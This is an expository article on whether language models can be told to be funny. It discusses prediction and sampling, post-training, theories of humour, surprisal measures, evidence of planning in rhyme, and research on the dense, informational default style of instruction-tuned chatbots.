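# Can a Language Model Be Told to Be Funny? Humour, Prediction and the Literal Default

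## What is being asked when a language model is told to be funny

A language model is a computer program that writes by estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests, and people often request jokes. Programs that make jokes are older than chatbots. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of computational humour, goes back to pun generators of the 1990s such as JAPE, which fitted entries from a dictionary of word meanings into fixed patterns. A chatbot doesn't need such patterns. A user can type "tell me a joke about marriage" and get a reply in the form of a joke. If the request leaves out the word "joke", the reply will probably read more like an encyclopaedia entry. Both tendencies come from how developers train the model.

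### Predicting a punch line

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are chunks of text, which *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes as words, parts of words or single characters. At each position in the training text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model. To write, the program gets the model's probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

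One of Mae West's lines is "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." Suppose a model has reached "I'm not ready for" and has only four words to choose from. In this invented example, the model gives "it" a probability of 70%, "marriage" 20%, "that" 8% and "an" 2%. The joke needs "an". A real model may give "an" a much higher probability because its training text repeats this famous line. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, "it" has a surprisal of about half a bit and "an" about 5.6 bits.

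The output depends on the sampling method, which is the rule for picking a token from the forecast. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so it gives the remark "I'm not ready for it" every time. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities gives "an" one time in fifty. Most systems have used an adjustable setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, each probability $p$ becomes $p^{1/\tau}$, and the program rescales the results to add up to one. With $\tau = 0.5$, the chance of "an" drops below 0.1%. With $\tau = 2$, it rises to about 8%, while the chance of "it" falls to 49%.

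Raising the temperature is a poor way to control humour because it makes every unlikely word more probable, and nearly all the unlikely words in a real vocabulary are rubbish. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that always seeking the likeliest text is the wrong aim for open-ended writing, and that the forecast is unreliable in its far tail. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together hold most of the probability. In the example, a 95% cutoff removes "an" along with the rubbish. Users also cannot always change the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts a temperature setting and offers one for "thinking effort" instead.

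### How a request becomes a request

To a base model, an instruction is just more text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates this with GPT-3, a base model trained to predict the next word of internet text. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing a pattern, as if the words stood on "a random webpage". Some webpages do contain lists of prompts, so a base model might likewise continue "Tell me a joke about marriage" with "Tell me a joke about divorce".

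A base model can still produce an answer if the request is placed in the right context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the older method, which is to lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, put the request in the user's turn, and let the model continue with the assistant's. The model is still predicting text, but its prediction is now conditional on the dialogue, so different continuations are likely. A request for a joke works the same way, by making joke-like text more probable.

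Post-training, meaning all training after the prediction stage, makes this behaviour dependable and produces an instruction-tuned model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on examples of requests paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers.

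Preference tuning comes next. Here the training signal is a comparison between answers, where supervised fine-tuning supplies a single answer to imitate. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score $r$ that would predict their choices. If two answers score $r_a$ and $r_b$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

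$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its fine-tuned state. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Developers still build on this sequence of training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and further reinforcement learning.

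Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer a request for a joke with a joke, patterned on those in its training examples. Preference tuning can make the jokes funnier only if the raters saw jokes and picked the funnier ones. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful, truthful and harmless, so humour counted, if at all, as part of being helpful. Their contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Agreement on jokes is probably lower, since people "rarely agree on what is funny", according to *Jokes Aside* (2026), a study of double meanings.

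In 2022, OpenAI thought of post-training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the prediction stage. If that is right, what a base model learned from comic writing is still there after post-training, and the problem is how to elicit it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) partly supports this view but also complicates it. It compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions could tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models contained the relevant information but used it poorly in their answers, and on average post-training made the answers worse. On another task, judging negated statements, post-training fixed the answers of several models. Neither task involves humour, but the results show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it has learned, and that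 post-training can make them a better or a worse one.

### What a joke requires of its writer

Philosophers and psychologists have not settled on one account of humour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* calls the incongruity theory dominant in both fields. On this theory, a set-up creates an expectation and the punch line violates it. Some psychologists, including Jerry Suls and Thomas Shultz, add that the listener must then resolve the clash by finding a reading on which the odd part fits. In the Mae West line, "institution" first means a social custom and then a place that locks people up, and the listener enjoys catching the shift. Shultz held that incongruity without resolution is only nonsense. The writer therefore has to know what the audience will expect, break that expectation, and have a second meaning ready that the audience can find quickly. *Comedy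 is funnier when it is easier to process* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026), a recent study of stand-up and similar material, likewise reports that surprise alone is not enough and that ease of processing helps the incongruity make sense.

Incongruity isn't enough to make something funny, since an unexpected death is incongruous and nobody laughs at it. McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed in *Benign Violations* that people are amused when something seems both wrong and harmless at the same time. In one of their experiments, 66 people read short scenarios in two versions, such as a son who snorts his dead father's ashes and a son who buries them. Readers reported laughing at 44% of the versions that broke a norm and 5% of the others. In another experiment, about a church that raffled off a Hummer, 92% of people who never went to church were amused, compared with 62% of churchgoers. On this theory, a writer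 needs to know which norms the audience holds and how strongly, because the same line can be flat to one reader, funny to another and offensive to a third.

The superiority theory is the oldest of the three. Thomas Hobbes attributed laughter to "sudden glory", the pleasure of finding oneself better than someone else or than one's former self. On this view, a writer must supply a target whom the audience is willing to look down on. Francis Hutcheson objected in the eighteenth century that people laugh at odd figures of speech that have no victim, and that a rich man who passes beggars feels better off without finding them funny. The theory has not regained acceptance as a general account of laughter, but it still describes much mockery, which a model trained to be harmless may well avoid.

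These accounts stress different things, so they can all be partly true. *HumorGen* (2026), which builds a joke-writing system around comic personas drawn from such theories, concedes that they offer no recipe for making a joke. In *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, a short essay by a psychologist, Elson (2025) argues that language models reproduce the patterns humour leaves in text but have no explicit model of incongruity or superiority. That may not be a handicap, since many funny people have no theory of humour either. Loakman and colleagues see a more basic obstacle in training for likely text, which works against the incongruity a joke needs.

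### Four questions under one name

"Can a model be told to be funny?" may mean, first, whether it writes in the form of a joke when asked. This is the easiest ability to check and to mistake for success. The pun "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time", which Loakman and colleagues cite as an example of lazy punning, has two senses of "dock" and the structure of a joke, but it spells out both senses and so leaves the reader nothing to work out. The computer scientist Tony Veale made the same distinction in a keynote abstract in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum)* (2025). He wrote that chatbots can talk like comedians, but that a short joke also needs a mechanism that "snaps shut" on its audience.

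Whether people laugh at a joke is an empirical question, and the answer varies by audience, as the Hummer raffle shows. A rating from one panel of people of the same age and country, reading silently on a screen, measures only how funny that panel found the joke.

A joke can also be funny without being new. Someone who hears it for the first time will laugh whether the model composed it or copied it, so high ratings are weak evidence that the model invented the joke. A model asked for a joke may give a stock joke, an existing one reproduced with little or no change, as ChatGPT did in 2023 when users repeatedly asked it for jokes.

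A model might also joke without being asked. To do this well, it would have to recognise from the conversation that a joke is welcome and produce one that suits the moment. Most tests cannot detect this ability because they instruct the model to write a joke. In the 2026 SemEval contest that *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes, each system received 300 items per language, nearly all of them news headlines, and had to write a joke for every one. A system could do well in that contest without ever joking unprompted in an ordinary conversation.

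### Three ways of being straight

The complaint that chatbots write "straight" is just as loose. It can mean that the text is literal: it means what it says, with no irony, hint or double sense. It can mean that the text is earnest, written to inform or help and without play. Or it can mean formal, in the sense of dense and impersonal prose, the register of a report. (A register is the manner of language suited to a situation, and a model's default register is the one it uses when the request names none.)

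Formality, earnestness and literalness often occur together in reference works, which makes them easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the others. A funeral speech full of metaphor is earnest but not literal. A chatty recipe is earnest and literal but not formal. A mock legal contract between a cat and its owner is formal but not earnest, and its formality makes it funny. Asking a chatbot to "sound casual" may therefore remove the formality but leave the answer earnest and literal. Humour has more to do with literalness and earnestness than with formality. Loakman and colleagues point out that it often depends on what a speaker leaves unsaid, and McGraw and Warren point out that it arises where people take the situation to be safe and not serious.

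### Which evidence bears on which question

Researchers have come at the subject from several sides, and their findings often seem to conflict only because they answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Reason from the training objective to the text a model can produce | Whether anything in principle stops a predictor from being surprising |
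| Measurement of ordinary prose | Count features of text that models write with no style requested | How formal the default register is and, in suitable conversations, whether jokes appear unasked |
| Repeated sampling | Send the same joke request many times | Whether the model takes up joke form, and how often it repeats itself |
| Human ratings and comedians' accounts | Have people score or compare jokes; ask professionals who have worked with a model | Whether people laugh, and what a working writer finds missing |
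| Tests of models as judges | Compare a model's choice of the funnier joke with people's choices | Whether a model could sort its own good jokes from its bad ones |
| Prompting experiments | Change the request and keep the model | How much asking differently can achieve |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Train the model further on humour | Whether different training gets what asking could not |

Testing whether a model's jokes are new always requires a search for earlier versions, because even a varied set of outputs may consist entirely of old jokes. A chatbot's poor result is not enough to show that prediction is at fault, because the chatbot has also been through post-training. To separate the effects of prediction and post-training, an experimenter has to give the base model and its instruction-tuned version the same task.

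## Does predicting likely text rule out surprise?

A popular explanation for weak AI jokes is that a language model's training works against comedy. Ajayi and Mitra write in *HumorGen* that next-token prediction "inherently conflicts" with the surprise and incongruity a joke needs. According to this argument, a joke works only if its punch line surprises the audience, but training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next, so the model learns to write likely text. An audience expects likely text and so can't be surprised by it, which would mean that a model trained to predict text can't be funny.

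Other writers have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. *OpenMic* (2026), which presents a system for writing stand-up comedy, adds that many jokes must keep two readings open until the punch line, while next-token prediction often favours a single continuation. A post on the blog emnudge.dev (2024) compares language models with Markov chains, the simpler programs that generally supply the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. Markov chains are worse at writing a sentence on request, but the post argues that accuracy isn't what makes something funny, so on this view a worse predictor may even be funnier.

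Ajayi and Mitra don't treat the conflict as absolute. Their remedy is mostly more training on next-token prediction, this time with jokes. They report that it helped, which would be impossible if prediction itself ruled out humour.

### What training rewards

Training rewards a language model for giving every possible continuation the right probability, including the unlikely ones. It doesn't reward the model for writing likely text, so the argument that prediction rules out surprise fails.

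Suppose that a certain set-up occurs many times in the training text and that a joke follows it in 2% of cases. Each time, the model's penalty is the surprisal of whatever did follow. If the model gives the joke a probability of 2%, its average penalty is 0.14 bits. If it gives the joke only 0.1%, it does slightly better on the ordinary endings and much worse on the jokes, and the average rises to 0.20 bits. In general, if $p(x)$ is how often each continuation $x$ really occurs and $q(x)$ is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

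$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$$

and it is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. A perfect predictor that drew its text at random from its own forecast would produce jokes exactly as often as the people who wrote its training text, and the jokes would be as surprising as theirs.

A preference for likely text can also arise after the model has made its forecast, when the program picks tokens from it. This is a separate problem from the training objective, because a developer can change how the program picks tokens without retraining the model. *HumorGen* treats the two as the same, attributing the problem to the training objective in one place and to token selection in another.

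### Surprising for the listener, likely for the comedian

The argument also treats "likely" as a property of the text alone, when it depends on who is predicting and what they know. A punch line can be very unlikely to someone who expects a serious remark but fairly likely to someone who knows a comedian is talking.

In *Does Not Compute*, Veale gives the example of someone who calls a vaccination campaign "a jab well done". A language model gives this wording a much lower probability than "a job well done". A program can use that gap to correct odd phrases, as Gmail did when it underlined Veale's joke about planning to see a time-travel film again "last week". It can also use the gap to find odd phrases worth keeping. It can create one by replacing a word in a familiar idiom with a similar-sounding word that is improbable there but fits the wider topic.

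He, Peng and Liang had already built a system on this principle in *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019). To pun on "hare", it took a sentence about a hair cut from a large collection of ordinary books, changed "hair" to "hare", and put a related animal near the start, producing "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut." Human evaluators judged 31% of the system's attempts to be puns, compared with 9% for an earlier neural network. The system did not need to learn from a collection of jokes, but its designers had to tell it how a pun works, whereas a chatbot may get only the word "joke".

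That one word can still do a lot, because it changes which kind of author the text probably comes from. A model's training text has many kinds of authors, and its forecast behaves roughly like a weighted average over those who might have written the words so far. In an invented example, comic writers make up 5% of the plausible authors of a set-up, and serious writers the other 95%. A certain punch line has a probability of 2% under the comic writers and 0.001% under the serious ones. Its overall probability is

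$$0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. Now the user adds an instruction to be funny, which raises the share of comic writers to 80%. The same sum gives about 1.6%. The punch line is 16 times as likely as before, although the model has learned nothing new.

For a listener who takes the set-up for a serious remark, the punch line still has a probability of 0.001%, or a surprisal of 16.6 bits, against about 6 bits for the model that has read the instruction. Even without the instruction, seeing the punch line raises the probability that a comic writer wrote the text from 5% to 99%, by Bayes' rule. Someone who gets a joke makes a similar revision when they stop thinking the remark was odd and realise it was a joke.

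Language models carry information about what an audience expects. Zhang (2025), in *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses*, had a language model predict how two stories would continue and measured how far each actual event departed from the prediction. This measure correlated with the surprise that people reported and with an estimate of surprise from their brain scans. A comic writer needs to know what an audience expects, so good prediction is useful, although the study tested stories rather than jokes.

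### Why the likeliest joke is an old one

The surprise argument is right about one use of a model, picking the single most likely joke. If a punch line has a 2% chance among everything a comic writer might say at that point, many comic writers must already be using it. Even if new jokes together have most of the probability, it is split among thousands of them, so each has only a tiny chance.

In the invented example, suppose that no other punch line has a probability above 0.1% under the comic writers. A program that samples punch lines according to these probabilities will give the familiar one about one time in fifty, while a program that picks the most likely punch line will give it every time. A program that picks the most likely ending overall may not give a joke at all. If the serious writers have a favourite ending with a probability of 10%, its overall probability after the instruction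 is 2%, which is higher than the familiar punch line's 1.6%.

Asking for "the funniest joke ever" changes which jokes are likely, but the likeliest answer is still one that many people have given. Post-training may favour familiar jokes further through typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text.

Random drawing avoids the stock joke, but the 49 other endings include whatever comic writers commonly produce, and much of that is bad. So the mixture example shows how a predictor can produce a surprising joke, but not that the joke will be good.

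### How surprising punch lines are

We can test the argument's first premise, that a joke must surprise, by using a language model as the listener. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, did this with GPT-2, a base model from 2019. They collected 1,526 two-sentence jokes and the same number of ordinary sentence pairs, and measured the average surprisal per token of each second sentence, given the first. The jokes tended to score higher, but a classifier using only this score correctly distinguished jokes from non-jokes 55.7% of the time, compared with 49.6% for guessing. A classifier that used word meanings instead reached 82.3%, and adding surprisal raised that by less than one percentage point.

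GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, and averaging over a whole sentence can bury the one word that makes the joke. He and colleagues looked at that word directly. One of their examples is about a person who swallows food colouring and has "dyed a little inside". Judged by its neighbours alone, "dyed" is far less likely than "died". Judged by the whole sentence, with the colouring in it, the gap should be smaller. For any context $c$, they measured the gap as

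$$S(c) = -\log\frac{p(\text{pun word}\mid c)}{p(\text{expected word}\mid c)}$$

and scored each sentence by dividing the gap in the nearby context by the gap in the whole sentence. A high score means that the word is odd where it stands but makes sense in the light of the rest, which is close to what the incongruity theory requires.

The score distinguished puns from other sentences well. Across a mixed set of puns and ordinary sentences, it had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings of funniness. The researchers also put the expected word back into each pun, so that a cow saved someone's life by "divine intervention" instead of "bovine intervention". The average rating fell from 1.13 standard deviations above the raters' mean to 0.05. Among puns alone, however, the correlation between score and funniness was 0.26 in one collection and 0.08 in another, and neither figure was statistically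 significant. Surprise therefore seems to help make a sentence a pun without making the pun a good one. A measure of whether separate words in the sentence supported each of the two meanings did better at comparing puns with each other.

*Timing is Everything* (2026), a study of timing in comedy, is more favourable to such measures. It describes them as effective at predicting the ratings of written jokes. Its main criticism is that they leave out the timing of a live performance.

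Studies that ask people about their own surprise don't agree. *To Resolve or Not To Resolve, that Is the Question*, a brain-scan study, reports that participants found jokes with a resolvable incongruity both more surprising and funnier than absurd ones. Creative Standup, a site that teaches comedy, describes an early experiment by a researcher named Kenny in which one group sorted jokes by how surprising the punch lines were and another rated how funny they were. The least surprising jokes were rated funniest. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight, but it is a reason not to assume that more surprising jokes are funnier.

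Chatbots can produce improbable words. Govindarajan and Biester (2025), in *Dark & Stormy*, studied the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which invited people to write the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. They gave several models the rules and one example and had each write 1,000 entries. They then used a small base model, Gemma 3, to count the tokens that were not among its 1,000 most likely predictions. Human entries had an average of 5.1 such tokens per sentence, DeepSeek-V3.1's had 6.2 and GPT-5's had 9.2. DeepSeek's sentences were about a third longer than the human ones, so its rate per token was a little lower. GPT-5's sentences, which included phrases such as "tragic omelet" and "overripe chandelier", were about as long as the human ones, so its rate was higher.

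GPT-5 had been through post-training and still wrote far more surprising text than people did when the task called for it. Gemma scored the sentences without seeing the request, like the listener in the mixture example. GPT-5 had been given the contest rules, so an overripe chandelier may have been quite a likely thing for it to write. Govindarajan and Biester didn't test whether the entries were funny, but they concluded that the models imitated the form of the contest and exaggerated its features. This is a different problem from predictability, and pushing a model towards even less likely words would probably make it worse.

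### Jokes without an intention to amuse

A second argument against predictors concerns intention rather than probability. People who tell jokes guess what the listener knows and will tolerate, and choose their words to get a laugh. In *Are You Joking?*, an undergraduate dissertation in linguistics, MacNeil (2025) draws on work by Murray Shanahan, Emily Bender and others to argue that language models generate text purely statistically, and so cannot have communicative intentions or recognise them in others. On this account, a model has no audience in mind and isn't trying to amuse anyone. It can at best simulate the abilities that joking requires.

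MacNeil tested GPT-4o on writing and judging jokes and rated its performance moderate to poor. That result can't settle whether predicting likely text rules out surprise, partly because MacNeil was the only human judge and because people who intend to be funny also tell poor jokes.

The usual reply is that a good predictor of human writing has to model the goals of the humans who wrote it. Transcripts of stand-up shows often mark where the audience laughed. To predict those marks well, a model needs some internal measure of what makes an audience laugh. It can better predict the comedian's next line if it also represents what the comedian is trying to do, such as lead the audience towards one meaning of "institution" before switching to the other. When the model generates a comedian's lines, that representation shapes the text much as an intention would. A listener can find the line funny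 whether or not the representation counts as a real intention, which is a question for philosophers of mind.

This reply explains how a predictor could write as if it wanted to amuse, but it leads to a better objection. If a model imitates people who joke, it will tend to joke as they typically do. In 2019, before chatbots were common, He and colleagues made this point about puns. They wrote that even with a large collection of puns to learn from, sampling from the learned distribution would be unlikely to give truly novel sentences, because creative writing requires "deviating from the norm" and standard methods "seek to mimic the norm". Someone who wants to be funny will throw away a dull joke and try again, but a predictor of that person's published text has no such reason to, and most published jokes are not very good.

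The objection is stronger against a single answer than against many, because a distribution includes its best cases as well as its typical ones. If one joke in 200 from a typical joker is excellent, then 200 independent draws have a 63% chance of including at least one. Somebody still has to find it, and a model can do that only if it can tell good jokes from bad ones. Post-training also complicates the objection, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards outputs that score well, whether or not they are typical of human writing. If funny jokes scored well, the model would be trained towards something closer to a comedian's goal.

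### Planning towards an ending

A comedian often thinks of the punch line first and builds the set-up to fit it. If a language model chose its endings only when it reached them, its jokes would depend on luck. *OpenMic* gives this as a reason for adding explicit planning to its system, arguing that a model that writes in one go tends to produce either coherent stories that aren't funny or one-liners with no build-up.

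The best evidence on whether models plan comes from rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a word they had chosen at the line break, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

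In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models, and divided it into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. A joke needs both, because a punch line chosen in advance doesn't work unless the set-up prepares for it.

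In the simplest test, models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". A model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an". The model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the successful models worse at this, so those features helped determine which article the models wrote.

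Couplets were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The researchers then removed the last word of each resulting line and found that the remaining words mostly didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original line did. The models had picked a sound in advance, but it had little effect on the rest of the line, although the larger ones sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

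Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme was concentrated at the end of the first line and at the line break, and that the signal at the line break appeared only in larger models. But reading a future word from a model's internal state doesn't prove that the model uses it. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, one could also predict the future output of a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan at the line break in open models, though its method could detect a plan only through features that directly write a rhyming word.

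None of these experiments tested punch lines, and rhyme is easier in two ways. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound that the second must end on, so the model has a short list of candidates. In a joke, the model has to write the set-up itself, and the set-up and punch line are linked by meaning, sometimes across several sentences. Rhyme is also common in the training text. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models develop special features for rhyming sounds because poems and nursery rhymes are so frequent on the web. It found no comparable features for code or cooking, but cautions that models may still plan there in ways its method can't detect, which could also be true of jokes.

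Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, first for the tasks where planning most improves their predictions. They also mention that prediction gives models little practice at planning, because during training a model always continues from the human author's words and never from its own. When it learns from a written joke, a person has already written the set-up, and the model only has to recognise where it leads. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own earlier words, which may do more to encourage planning.

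These results give a low estimate of how much current chatbots plan, because planning grew with size in the Qwen-3 models and the best public models are far more capable. A model can also plan by drafting before it answers. It still predicts every token in the draft, but it can write the punch line first, compose a set-up for it, and show the user only the finished joke.

### What theory leaves open

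In principle, predicting likely text does not rule out humour. A model can give a high probability to a line that its audience would find very unlikely, and nothing in the training objective prevents it from representing a comedian's aims or preparing an ending. But the numbers above are invented, and only experiments can show how much weight a particular chatbot gives to comic writing when nobody has asked for a joke, how much a request changes that weight, and how many of the resulting jokes are funny.

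## How instruction-tuned models write by default

Users see only a chatbot's finished text, so they can't observe how much weight it gives to comic writing when nobody has asked for a joke, but linguists can measure the features of the text itself. Several groups have had models write news, fiction, essays and conversation, counted grammatical features in the results, and compared the counts with those for human writing. They found that instruction-tuned models tend towards the dense, noun-heavy prose people use to convey information, even in registers where people don't write that way.

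### Continuing what a person began

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, film and television scripts, and speech such as podcasts. They took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text, gave each model the first chunk, and told it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's continuation with the second human chunk.

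They tested six models. Two were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, both from OpenAI. The other four were versions of Meta's Llama 3: a base model and an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and the same pair with 70 billion. The models sometimes refused or gave answers too short to use, which left 8,290 texts that all six had continued. A program then counted 66 features of grammar and wording, using a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

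| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "leaning on his agility" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as the subject | "That she won is surprising" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "schools and hospitals" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "the window was broken" | about half |

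GPT-4o wrote, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The sentence describes three actions, two of them in participial clauses. Someone describing the fight to a friend would probably use three short sentences. GPT-4o also uses few passives, so its prose isn't simply that of an old-fashioned official report.

GPT-4o's vocabulary was just as distinctive. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The instruction-tuned models also used certain obscenities less than 1% as often as people did. Swearing is common in film scripts and stand-up, so even a funny model will have trouble matching either if it avoids swearing.

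### The effect of post-training

The base and instruction-tuned versions of each Llama 3 model did the same task, so the experiment can separate the effects of prediction and post-training. The base models used Biber's features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned models shared many of GPT-4o's preferences. If the dense style came from the training text, the base models would write that way too.

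A simple statistical classifier gave a similar result. It could tell an instruction-tuned model's text from human text more than 90% of the time, compared with about 75% for the base models and 50% for guessing. Model size made little difference to style. The base models weren't better writers, however. The smaller one used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated it 308 times in a single document.

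Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also had models continue human texts, using 16 models and a collection of contemporary British English. They scored each text on six dimensions that Biber derived from features that tend to occur together. His main dimension runs from "involved" prose, with many pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe", to "informational" prose, with many nouns and long words. Most models shifted the texts towards the informational end.

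The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human writers overall. Its continuations differed from theirs about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts had nearly the same scores as one another. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style across the models, although one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people very well at 1 and very badly at 0. Token sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern.

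The same study also compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that continues a text. The two wrote similar news and academic prose but differed in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance. This would fit the idea that post-training changes playful registers the most, but the evidence is weak because the text-continuing version had also been preference-tuned and so wasn't a true base model.

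The Llama 3 results are good evidence that instruction tuning produced the style in that family, but they don't show which part of the tuning did it, and developers haven't published enough about the process to tell. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and the tuned Llama models may differ because their raters had different preferences or because their tuning used different tasks, such as summarising. Either factor might also have contributed to the dense style the models share. For example, a model that has practised thousands of summaries could well learn to pack information into nouns. Johndrow reports in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, a news article from the researchers' university, that they also think a wider range of models is needed to establish how much instruction tuning matters.

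### Asking without a sample of the style

Most users describe what they want from a chatbot rather than giving it 500 words to imitate, so the model has to work out the right register itself. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* with seven open instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. Their prompts described a situation, such as the speakers and topic of a conversation, but contained none of the human text. The models wrote in five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, stories for an online forum, and BBC news.

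The researchers needed a measure of how far a whole collection of texts was from human writing. They gave every pair of texts a similarity score $k$, which is 1 if the two have identical feature counts and falls towards 0 as the counts diverge. If $h$ and $h'$ are human texts, $m$ and $m'$ are model texts, and a bar means an average over all such pairs, the squared distance is

$$\overline{k(h,h')}+\overline{k(m,m')}-2\,\overline{k(h,m)}$$

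If models wrote just as people do, a mixed pair would be as similar as a matched pair and the distance would be zero. Two samples of human text almost never differed by more than 0.0025. Every model differed from human text by more than this in every register.

Conversation was much harder for the models than how-to articles. All seven wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones, with more of the features of written exposition. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little, although it greatly improved the smallest Llama's stories and news. These results are discouraging for humour, since people do much of their joking in conversation and very little in how-to articles.

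An older experiment gives some support to the impression that chatbots write like an encyclopaedia. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared student essays and Wikipedia articles written by GPT-3.5 in November 2023 with 50 human texts of each kind, measuring how often each text used common function words such as "the", "not" and "they". Human essays differed clearly from human Wikipedia articles. When the prompt told the model to pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay, the result resembled a human Wikipedia article more than a human essay. With a differently worded prompt, the model's essays and articles differed more from each other, but still less than the human ones did.

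Models also change the register of text that people have already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised their essays in response to the comments. The researchers gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model.

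When the students revised, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, pronouns fell by 40 to 60% and adjectives rose by 57 to 90%. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31 to 56%. One student had written that the technology might sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". Gemini, asked to expand the essay, kept the idea but dropped the film reference, which was the lightest touch in the passage, and wrote instead of "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality".

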